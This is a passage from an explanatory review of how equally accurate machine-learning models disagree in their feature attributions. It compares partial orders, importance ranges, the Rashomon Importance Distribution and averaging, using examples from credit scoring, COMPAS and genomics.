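| Network C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
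| Mean | 4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The mean ranks savings first, the checking balance second and loan duration third, even though two of the three networks, B and C, rank the checking balance first. Network A ranks it last. All three networks rank savings above loan duration, so the unanimity rule keeps only that claim and leaves the checking balance unranked.

Mathematicians call such an incomplete ranking a partial order. Its comparisons can be chained. If every model ranks savings above duration and duration above age, then every model ranks savings above age. A majority rule doesn't guarantee this. If three models rank three features as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, then two models rank feature 1 above 2, two rank 2 above 3, and two rank 3 above 1, so the majority comparisons form a cycle.

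Laberge and colleagues prove that every relation in their partial orders also holds in the rankings that existing approaches produce. This is true of a mean ranking because a score that is larger in every model is also larger on average. But the models must agree on the sign of each feature's score. If savings scores 1 in both of two models while duration scores 2 in one and −2 in the other, duration has the larger effect in each model but a mean of zero, so it ranks below savings.

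### The error tolerance

Raising the error tolerance can only add models to the set, and adding models can only remove claims from the partial order. With no tolerance, there is usually a single best model and a complete ranking, while a high enough tolerance removes every claim.

One of the three use cases that Laberge and colleagues present predicts house prices with additive models, which sum a separate function of each feature. Such a model is linear in its adjustable parameters $\omega$. Under squared loss, moving away from the best parameters $\hat\omega$ raises the loss by $(\omega-\hat\omega)^\top A\,(\omega-\hat\omega)$, where the matrix $A$ depends on the variances and correlations of the inputs. If two features have scores of known sign, the gap between them is a linear function $c^\top\omega$. Over all models within a margin $\delta$ of the best loss, this gap covers the interval

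$$c^\top\hat\omega \pm \sqrt{\delta\; c^\top A^{-1} c}$$

A single calculation thus checks infinitely many models. Suppose floor area adds €10,000 more than garage size to the predicted price of a house, and the second term is €6,000. Every model in the set then ranks floor area higher, because the difference is larger than the second term. Quadrupling the tolerance doubles the second term to €12,000, and that claim no longer holds. Laberge and colleagues found consistent interpretations of single predictions and of whole models in their use cases, but the number depends on the chosen tolerance.

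The formula also shows which claims disappear first. Suppose two balances have variance 1 and correlation 0.95, and an applicant is one standard deviation from the average on both. Compared with uncorrelated balances, the uncertainty is about 4.5 times as large for the difference between the two balances' scores and about 28% smaller for their sum. Good models therefore agree fairly closely on the total credit but can split it between the balances in many ways, and averaging those splits would tend to produce a near tie. A lender could treat the balances as one feature and recover a claim that all the models support.

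Random forests allow a similar shortcut because their predictions are averages over trees. If the candidate models are all the forests that can be built from at least $m$ trees in a large pool, the lowest score a feature can have is the mean of its $m$ lowest tree scores. Ordinary neural networks have no such shortcut, so an analyst has to train a sample of them, and the sample may miss networks that rank the features differently. If 5% of good networks reverse a given pair of features, there is a 29% chance that none of 24 randomly drawn networks does. A partial order computed from a sample therefore tends to include orderings that some good networks reverse.

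### Ranges of importance

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, report the lowest and highest importance that any good model gives a feature. They measure importance across a whole dataset. For a single model $f$, model reliance is

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss with the feature scrambled}}{\text{expected loss with the original data}}$$

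Scrambling gives each person the feature value of someone drawn at random, which preserves the feature's distribution but breaks its connection to the outcome. A model reliance of 1 means that the model does not depend on the feature, and a value of 2 means that its loss doubles without it. Model class reliance is the range of these values over the Rashomon set:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal R}\mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R}\mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

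Suppose savings and checking balances are always equal, and the outcome is that balance plus independent noise, both with variance 1. Every model $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$ whose weights sum to 1 is then optimal under squared loss, and its reliance on savings is $1+2\theta_1^2$. If the weights cannot be negative, reliance ranges from 1 to 3, so a good model may ignore savings or rely on them heavily. If negative weights are allowed, reliance has no upper limit. For example, a model with weights of 10 and −9 predicts just as well and has a reliance of 201. The range can therefore include values from models that nobody would deploy.

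Ranges are good evidence that a model does not rely heavily on a feature. Fisher and colleagues studied COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Because they could not inspect it, they considered a broad class of models that predict its scores and computed how much any accurate one could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate substitute relies on them as much as COMPAS does. A low mean could not support the same conclusion, because a few of the models could still rely heavily on race.

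Reporting the range of each feature's scores across models discards information about how features compare within each model. Suppose one network scores savings at 2 and duration at 1, and another scores them at 5 and 4. The range for savings (2 to 5) overlaps the range for duration (1 to 4), although both networks rank savings higher. A partial order would preserve that shared ranking.

### Distributions over models and datasets

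The Rashomon set can change when the data change slightly. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled a simulated dataset of 124 observations 500 times and found all the good models for each resample. The number of good models ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, the importance of a certain variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means unimportant, so some good models did not rely on it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would suggest that every good model needs it.

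Their remedy combines the resamples:

1. Draw a dataset of the original size from the original data, with replacement.
2. Find every model in its Rashomon set.
3. Compute each model's importance score for feature $j$ on that dataset.
4. Repeat, and average the resulting distributions.

The Rashomon Importance Distribution, or RID, is the expected share of good models that give feature $j$ an importance of at most $k$:

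$$\mathrm{RID}_j(k) = \mathbb{E}_{D_b}\left[\frac{|\{f\in\mathcal R_{D_b} : \phi_j(f,D_b)\le k\}|}{|\mathcal R_{D_b}|}\right]$$

Here $D_b$ is a resampled dataset and $\phi_j$ is any bounded importance measure. An analyst can compute a mean, an interval or the probability of a positive score from this distribution.

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated processes for which they knew the true importance of each variable. They computed intervals from one training set and checked them against 500 new datasets. RID's intervals contained the true process's importance about 95% of the time, whereas each competing method's intervals almost never contained it for at least one variable. RID was also more reproducible. On the noisy datasets, its intervals from independent samples had a median Jaccard similarity of 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance.

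One study used 100 gene-related variables to predict whether HIV-infected cells had a high or low viral load. The top-ranked variable was LINC00486, a gene no earlier work had linked to HIV. The study's method gave a 78.4% probability that the variable's importance was above zero, whereas model class reliance gave a range that included zero in 96.2% of resamples.

The two results are compatible. In nearly every resample, at least one good decision tree gained nothing from the gene, but most good trees did use it. Donnelly and colleagues overstate the finding when they call RID strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models, because the 96.2% figure indicates that a good model is usually possible without it.

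The 78.4% also depends on how one counts models. Each resample has equal weight, so a tree in a set of ten counts a thousand times as much as a tree in a set of ten thousand. For models with continuous parameters, RID measures volume in parameter space, which changes with how the model is written. For example, if a weight $\theta$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the models have a weight above 0.5. If the same weight is written as $u^2$, with $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 29% do. The 78.4% is best read as a share of models under a stated counting rule, not as the probability that the gene matters in the body.

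A distribution can also have several peaks. *EvoXplain* (2025) treats the explanations from repeated training runs as samples and tests whether they form one group or several. If half of the networks rely on savings and half on the checking balance, this approach would report two groups, while averaging the explanations would merge them.

### Stability as a step in data analysis

Donnelly and colleagues draw on veridical data science, a framework by the statistician Bin Yu based on predictability, computability and stability. For predictability, analysts set aside models that predict new data poorly before they interpret anything. Computability is whether the analysis is feasible with the available data and computing power. For stability, analysts repeat the work under reasonable changes, such as resampled data, another way of handling missing values, or a different model, and report how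 much the conclusion varies.

RID carries out part of this programme. It uses the Rashomon set to screen models for accuracy and resampling to perturb the data, but keeps the data cleaning and model class fixed. Under Yu's framework, analysts are expected to document and justify their choices, since a conclusion can look stable simply because they changed very little. The framework does not include a universal list of reasonable changes.

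### Which models are admitted

Brunet and colleagues show how much the result can depend on which models are included. For each of three datasets on credit and insurance risk, they formed two sets of nearly equivalent models. One contained 100 models that shared the best configuration and differed only in their training seeds. The other contained the top 36 of 1,224 models from a search over logistic regression and two types of neural network. The table shows how often two models from the same set gave an applicant a different signed top five, and how often a top-five feature changed sign. All figures are for SHAP scores with a background of 100 applicants.

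| Dataset | Different top five, seeds only | Different top five, best 36 | Sign change, seeds only | Sign change, best 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 67.2% | 90.3% | 9.3% | 54.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 47.1% | 69.8% | 10.4% | 29.0% |
| Safe Driver | 60.9% | 89.2% | 0.6% | 23.6% |

On the Safe Driver data, attribution signs almost never change when one configuration is retrained, but nearly a quarter of comparisons across the broader set of models contain a reversal. The models in the broader set also had different settings and training samples, so model class is only one possible cause.

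*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) examines model class more directly, using 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets between pairs of models that predicted the same label. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the two models' SHAP scores was below 0.5. Models of the same class agreed strongly, while trees and linear models agreed much less with each other. LIME showed the same pattern.

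A linear model gives feature $j$ the SHAP score $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, which doesn't depend on the values of the other features. A tree can learn that education matters more for people with long experience, so its score for education can depend on experience. More data will not remove this difference, because the linear model cannot represent the interaction.

The paper's theorem goes further and states that without interactions the gap between model classes disappears, which seems too strong. If risk drops suddenly once savings pass €1,000, a tree can reproduce the step, but a linear model can only approximate it with a slope. Applicants just above and just below €1,000 then get very different savings scores from the tree but nearly equal ones from the linear model, even without interactions.

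The finding of strong agreement within a class also has limits. When Thackshanaramana trained models of the same class on the same data, the rank correlation was exactly 1.000 with no variation. Training may have produced the same model each time, which can happen with boosted trees. In the studies by Brunet and colleagues and by Black and colleagues, neural networks that differed only in their random seed often disagreed. Including several classes therefore reveals disagreement that a single class would hide, but models of one class can still disagree.

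How much models disagree can depend on which source of randomness in training varies. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the training data, or only dropout, the random switching-off of units during training. Varying the initial weights often spread the networks' accuracy more widely, so fewer of them came close enough to the best to enter the Rashomon set. But these networks often disagreed more in their predictions, and on tabular data their attributions generally shared the fewest top features. The differences between the sources were smaller on images. The number of good models is therefore a poor measure of how much they disagree, and a lender that fixes the initial weights to make its results reproducible may miss much of the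 disagreement.

### Sampling for diversity

Researchers can rarely list every good model. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024), in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, note that ten binary features allow more than $9\times10^{20}$ decision trees of depth four or less. Their method starts from any trained reference model and searches for others whose loss is at most $1+\epsilon$ times the reference model's loss. Which models qualify therefore depends on the reference model as well as on $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a reference loss of 0.20 allows losses up to 0.21, while a reference loss of 0.22 allows losses up to 0.231.

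The method treats two models with the same attributions as redundant and tries to keep only one. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* reports that its sampler found ranges of attributions at least as wide as those from exhaustive methods, with up to about 100 times fewer models. A small, varied sample suits a range or a partial order, because one model that disagrees can change either. It would be a bad basis for a mean or for RID, because it gives a rare explanation the same weight as a common one.

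Li and colleagues represent other models as the reference model applied to transformed inputs. If the transformation only rescales each feature separately, a feature the reference model ignores has no effect in any sampled model. The sample could then miss a different way of making the prediction, much as noisy copies of a single network do.

### Confident predictions with uncertain reasons

Training many models and comparing their attributions is expensive, so a lender might hope to investigate only the applicants whose predictions are uncertain. Brunet and colleagues tested this with epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right. For $n$ models that give an applicant the default probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, it is approximately

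$$H\Big(\frac1n\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac1n\sum_i H(p_i)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$. The result is zero if all the models give the same probability and large if they confidently contradict each other.

On two of the three datasets, this uncertainty was almost unrelated to how well the explanations agreed, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations agreed less when predictions were more uncertain, with correlations from −0.34 to −0.58. The relationship is too weak and inconsistent for uncertainty to serve as a filter.

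Epistemic uncertainty is calculated only from the models' outputs for the applicant, so it can miss differences between their explanations. If one network uses only savings, another uses only the checking balance, and both give Alice an 80% chance of default, the epistemic uncertainty is zero even though their explanations have nothing in common. Ensembles that abstain when their members' votes are split can miss the same differences. A lender that wants to know whether its reasons are stable has to compare the models' explanations.

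### What to tell a refused applicant

If the lender in the three-network example deployed network B, the main reason for Alice's refusal was her checking balance, and the letter should say so. The mean would wrongly rank savings first. A partial order would show only that savings outrank loan duration, which is true of network B but omits the checking balance.

The summaries can help Alice decide what to do next. She may spend six months building up her checking balance and apply again, but the lender may have retrained its model by then. If the new model resembles network A, the higher balance will help her little. The ranges show this risk, since the checking balance scored anywhere from 1 to 5, while savings scored at least 3 in every network. Improving her savings is the safer plan, provided the scores reflect what a change would do. Brunet and colleagues similarly warn that explanations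 may be worthless or even harmful to applicants without some guarantee of how long a model will stay in use.

A lender that has not yet chosen a model can use the disagreement to help choose one. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2026) describes explanations as a way to tell equally accurate models apart and decide which to deploy. If one of the networks relied on the applicant's postcode, the lender could reject that network without losing accuracy. Averaging the attributions over all the networks would make it harder to spot.

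One objection is that ranges and partial orders are often too weak to act on. If a single tree among ten thousand contradicts a claim, the claim is removed from the partial order, however unusual that tree is. In 96.2% of resamples in the HIV study, a biologist could not have determined from the ranges alone whether the top gene mattered at all. Testing a gene's role costs tens of thousands of dollars per donor, so researchers need some order of priority, which a partial order does not provide when it leaves the genes unranked.

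This objection is strong when someone has to choose and can tolerate an occasional mistake. A biologist who tests the wrong gene loses one experiment, and RID's distribution is a sensible way to choose which gene to try first. The objection is weaker when the result will be treated as fact, as in a dispute over whether a lender's models depend on race. If the models don't all agree there, the conclusion depends on an arbitrary choice of model.

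Some of the weakness also comes from the analyst's settings. A looser tolerance or a broader class of models can leave a previously informative partial order with no comparisons, so analysts should show how the claims change with the tolerance instead of reporting them at only one value.

When the models agree on the signs, the mean ranking preserves every comparison that holds in all of them. An analyst can therefore report the mean and the partial order together by publishing the mean ranking and marking the unanimous comparisons. For Alice, the ranking would be savings, checking balance, then loan duration, with only the comparison between savings and loan duration marked as unanimous.

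## Whether averaged attributions recover the true signal

A feature ranking can be wrong about the world even if every good model supports it. Agreement between models helps someone looking for the genes that drive a disease only if it brings the attributions closer to the process that produced the data. Many researchers assume it does. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, the researchers treated the scores as evidence about real outcomes, such as why customers leave, and not just about a model's predictions. In leading journals the share was 16.1%.

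### True to the model or true to the data

SHAP comes in two versions, which differ in how they fill in the features outside the known set $S$. The interventional version, used so far, takes them from background rows and ignores how they relate to the known features. The observational or conditional version uses only values that fit the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

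Sarpong and Commey note that interventional and observational Shapley scores coincide only when the features are independent. Suppose a network's output is an applicant's savings. Savings and checking balance are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and both equal 1 for this applicant. The interventional scores are 1 for savings and 0 for the checking balance. The observational scores are 0.525 and 0.475, even though the output doesn't depend on the checking balance, because knowing that balance alone raises the expected output to 0.95 and the Shapley rule credits the balance with half of that.

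Some researchers reject the observational version because it confuses association with causation, while others reject the interventional one because it queries the model on combinations of values that never occur. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the right choice depends on the purpose. A refused applicant needs scores that are true to the model, because only features the model uses can change its decision. A biologist who uses the model only as a tool needs scores that are true to the data.

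For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to guaranteed because, in a linear model, a feature's interventional score equals the drop in log odds when that feature is set to its average.

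Chen and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of the weights and tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one.

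If the Lasso keeps the wrong one of two correlated genes, the causal gene gets an interventional score of zero and is lost among hundreds of others in the ranked list. Splitting the credit helps here because it puts both genes near the top, although it also adds a false lead.

Using a different model can also spread the credit. Elastic Net also penalizes squared weights, so it gives two identical genes weights of ½ and ½ (squares summing to ½) rather than 1 and 0 (summing to 1). With interventional scores, it recovered more true genes than the Lasso. It took seconds to fit, while the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

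Averaging over models also spreads credit between correlated features, much as the observational scores do for a single model.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) objects to the dichotomy and argues that conditional scores are true to both the model and the data. The scores do depend on both, but they can still be wrong about the world. If only the checking balance affected repayment, savings would still get a higher conditional score in the network above. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) also showed that conditional scores are very sensitive to sparse data. If few past applicants resemble the one in question, the conditional average is computed from only a few rows.

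### Errors that every model shares

To see what averaging can do for someone who wants the truth about the data, let $t$ be the list of true scores and write model $k$'s attribution as

$$a_k = t + b + e_k$$

Here $b$ is the shared bias, the error that all the models have in common, and $e_k$ is model $k$'s own departure, with mean zero and expected squared length $v$. If the departures are independent, the mean of $M$ attributions has an expected squared error of

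$$\mathbb{E}\|\bar a - t\|^2 = \|b\|^2 + \frac{v}{M}$$

Suppose the squared bias is 3 and $v$ is 9. The expected error is 12 with one model, 3.9 with ten, and 3.09 with a hundred. The first ten models remove most of the error that averaging can remove. Adding more mainly reduces the remaining variance around a biased value, because averaging doesn't reduce the bias.

Suppose researchers train 30 classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals. One hospital treats most of the severe cases, and its machines print a small marker in the corner of every image. The marker predicts the disease well in these data, so all 30 networks learn to rely on it. Every saliency map highlights the corner, and the average map highlights it with hardly any noise. The average map is faithful to every network, since blanking out the marker would change all their outputs. But the marker only identifies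 the hospital and is not a sign of disease in the lungs. Adding more seeds or more patients from the same two hospitals would not reduce this error. Images from a third hospital without the marker could expose it.

Evidence of shortcut learning can persist when a model is retrained. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) measures shortcut learning through correlations between models' attributions, and reports that its main correlations were highly stable across training seeds for two image architectures.

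Averaging might even help the team find its mistake, because a bright corner is easier to notice on a less noisy map. But a radiologist can recognize the mistake only by knowing that pneumonia does not occur in the corner of an image. Nobody can tell from a ranking of 15,000 genes that one of them only marks which laboratory processed the sample.

### Averaging over ten accurate models

Wang and colleagues tested averaging on 81 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 cases and a known formula behind the outcome. The datasets had 10, 20 or 30 features and up to ten squared terms and ten interactions. They scored SHAP and LIME on direction alignment and strength alignment. Direction alignment is how often a small change in a feature moves its attribution the same way as the true outcome. Strength alignment is the Spearman correlation between the model's importance ranking and the ranking from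 the true formula.

With the best model for each dataset, alignment was high on average but had a long tail of failures. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength alignment and LIME's direction alignment both fell to about 0.5, which is close to guessing for direction.

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues averaged the attributions of ten models from different families, all within three percentage points of the best accuracy, and compared the result with the attribution of the most accurate model. Averaging did not reliably bring the explanations closer to the process that generated the data. According to the appendix, SHAP's direction alignment became significantly worse, LIME's strength alignment became significantly better, and the other two measures did not change significantly.

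The main text contradicts this and states that averaging improved SHAP's direction alignment. It also states that averaging LIME over random seeds improved direction alignment, while the appendix reports that it made alignment worse. The appendix is probably right, since it describes each comparison with its significance test. In both accounts, the long tail of failures remained.

The result may be weak partly because there was little variance to remove. Across the ten models, a feature's rank varied on average by only about 10% of the number of features, or two places out of 20. Some features varied more, including one that ranked first in one model and eleventh in another.

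Averaging also could not remove some of the remaining error. In each dataset, one feature was built from another with a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1. In the 27 of 81 datasets where the correlation was 1, the two features were identical. If two such features have true weights of 0.9 and −0.8 and appear in no squared or interaction terms, their combined weight is 0.1. The true formula ranks both as important, but a model cannot learn the separate weights from the data, so accurate models will tend to underrate both.

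Averaging can make the ordering of features worse even as it reduces the squared error. Suppose the shared bias gives an irrelevant feature an average lead of 1 over a relevant one, and this lead varies between models with a standard deviation of 2. A single model ranks the two features correctly 31% of the time, by chance. An average of 25 independent models ranks them correctly less than 1% of the time.

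Disagreement between the ten models was more useful than their average. Across datasets, agreement between the models' SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with strength alignment, while agreement between their predictions correlated at only 0.09, so a researcher can use conflicting rankings as a warning. The 0.79 correlation overstates how far agreement can be trusted, because these simulations contained nothing like the hospital marker, on which all the models would agree.

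More training data also increases agreement between attributions. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) compared SHAP scores from accurate models on five public datasets. The scores varied widely with fewer than 128 training samples and gradually converged as the number of samples grew. The true attributions for those datasets are unknown, so the experiment could not show whether the models converged on the right answer.

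### A range that contains the truth

Li and colleagues tested sets of models on a problem with an exact algebraic solution. They trained models to solve $ax^2 + bx + c = 0$ from 12,000 random examples, with the three coefficients as independent inputs. They measured each coefficient's true importance by how much the exact formula's error grows when that coefficient is shuffled, which gave 17.61 for $a$, 13.52 for $b$ and 0.84 for $c$.

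One study sampled a Rashomon set around each of three reference models, two neural networks and a random forest. In every case, the range of importance scores across the sampled models contained the true value. This held even for the forest, which was less accurate and had importance scores further from the true values.

Li and colleagues conclude that considering a set of models can help approach the true attributions. Their result supports reporting a range, but they did not test an average. A range of 10 to 20 contains 17.61, but its midpoint is off by 2.61. A wider tolerance makes the range more likely to contain the truth but less informative. Their problem has three independent inputs, so it lacks the interchangeable features that make real data difficult.

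### Genes that predict drug synergy

The best evidence for averaging comes from cancer research. In *Uncovering expression signatures of synergistic drug response*, Janizek, Dincer and colleagues (2021) looked for genes that predict when two leukaemia drugs work better together than separately. They first built 240 datasets in which they knew which features determined the outcome. The inputs were independent features, groups of correlated features, or real gene expression from leukaemia patients. The simulated outcomes ranged from a simple sum to step functions and products of features. They scored each method on a scale where 1 meant that it ranked all the true features first and 0 meant that it did no better than chance.

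Every method scored perfectly on linear outcomes with independent features. With real gene expression and non-linear outcomes, all of them did poorly, and results varied a lot from model to model.

Choosing the most accurate model did not solve the problem. Janizek and colleagues trained 20 models of each of three types on resampled data. Across all the models, test error correlated negatively with feature discovery (−0.77 and −0.82 on two datasets), so more accurate models tended to discover features better. Among models of the same type, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.19, and none was significant. Accuracy could therefore help to choose between boosted trees and a linear model, but not between two boosted-tree models.

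On the hardest datasets, which had real gene expression and non-linear outcomes, ensembles recovered more true features on average than individual models, and their results varied less. All four reported comparisons had p-values below 0.001. An ensemble's SHAP attributions amount to the average of its members' attributions, so these results are also evidence about averaged attributions.

According to Janizek and colleagues, the gain comes from spurious correlations cancelling out over repeated training runs. Suppose six genes are closely correlated and only one is causal. Each model gives a high attribution to just one of them, which is the causal gene 30% of the time and each of the others 14% of the time. A single model is therefore usually wrong, but an average over 100 independent models ranks the causal gene first more than 95% of the time. This works only because the causal gene is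 selected more often than any other. If the laboratory measured one of its neighbours more precisely, that neighbour might be selected most often, and averaging would rank the wrong gene first just as reliably.

For the real application, they used tumour samples from 285 patients and tests of more than 130 drug pairs. Boosted trees predicted best, so they added boosted-tree models until the attributions stopped changing, which took 100 models. Many of the top-ranked genes, out of 15,377, had known links to blood cell development.

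They followed this up with gene lists from a separate dataset of sorted blood cells. Some drug pairs worked better together in tumours whose gene expression resembled that of stem cells, and others in tumours that resembled mature cells. This check doesn't depend on the attributions, but it uses the same synergy measurements, so it can't rule out bias in them. The venetoclax results are a small test with a known answer. The drug blocks the protein BCL-2, and its gene was an important predictor in the venetoclax-specific scores. For most of the other genes, the evidence is their biological plausibility.

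### Known motifs in DNA

Genomics seems to offer a better test, because biologists already know many motifs, the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. If a network predicts where a protein binds, its attributions should highlight that protein's motif.

The choice of benchmark can undermine tests of whether averaging recovers the true signal. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) criticizes an audit for reporting motif-overlap scores without the random baseline that its own guidelines require. Suppose matches to one protein's motif cover 5% of the positions in a sequence and matches to another's cover 20%. If 25% of the top-ranked positions fall on the motif, that is five times the chance rate for the first protein but only 1.25 times the chance rate for the second.

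The paper also shows that attributions have no motif to recover if a network can solve the task from the proportions of letters alone. A network that separates sequences by counting Gs and Cs does not need the motif, so an attribution with a low overlap score could still be fully faithful to that network. Averaging attributions across many such networks would not reveal a motif that none of them uses.

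Another difficulty comes from the gradients themselves. *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) notes that gradients leave the set of valid DNA sequences, which adds noise to attribution maps. A network receives four numbers at each position, one per letter, of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. They always sum to 1, so adding

$$c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

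to the network's output changes no prediction on real DNA but raises all four gradients at that position by $c$. If $c$ varies independently around zero from network to network, averaging 25 networks reduces its typical size to a fifth. Subtracting the mean of the four gradients removes it completely and needs only one network. It is therefore worth checking whether an ensemble's advantage survives this correction, since part of it may come from removing an error that has a cheaper cure.

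In *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation*, Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues (2026) train a single network to reproduce the distribution of an ensemble's predictions, aiming to make predictions more robust and easier to explain. Robust attribution maps help biologists plan experiments, but robustness concerns the $v/M$ part of the error. Estimating the bias requires comparing the maps with motifs or laboratory measurements. A comparison with motifs should include a chance baseline and a task that networks cannot solve without the motif.

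### Why the results differ

| Test | Inputs | Models | Source of the truth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10 to 30 features, at most one correlated pair | Ten from different families | Simulated formula | Average no more reliable than the best model |
| Li and colleagues | 3 independent features | Sets sampled around a reference model | Algebra | Range contained the truth, average untested |
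| Janizek and colleagues | Real gene expression, many correlated features | Resampled models of one type | Simulated outcomes | Ensemble better than individual models |

The error formula explains much of this pattern. In the leukaemia data, many genes could substitute for one another, so models trained on different resamples made different errors, and averaging could remove a lot of variance. In the business-research test, the models already ranked most features similarly and all shared errors such as those from the identical features.

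Janizek and colleagues compared ensembles with individual models of the same type, whereas Wang and colleagues compared the average with the single most accurate model. Accuracy was no guide to explanation quality in the first study, but it did matter in Wang and colleagues' simulations, where an extra five percentage points went with an increase of 0.104 in SHAP's direction alignment. Including nine models that were up to three points less accurate than the best one could therefore have lowered alignment by more than averaging raised it.

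Averaging helped more with resampled models of one type than with the ten models from different families, even though the ten were more varied by design. Diversity between models therefore does not explain the results by itself. Averaging helps when the models' errors differ, and models from different families can still share an error that comes from the data. The gains that Paillard and colleagues found for breast cancer genes and blood proteins have another source, since their ensembles predicted better and their importance scores depend on prediction error.

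This reading is tentative because the two simulation studies differ in the number of correlated features, the types of model, the measure of success and the model used for comparison. A cleaner experiment would increase only the number of interchangeable features, step by step, and compare the average with both a typical model and the most accurate one. If the formula is the right explanation, the average's advantage over a typical model should grow as the models' separate errors grow, and it should disappear when all the models share the added error.
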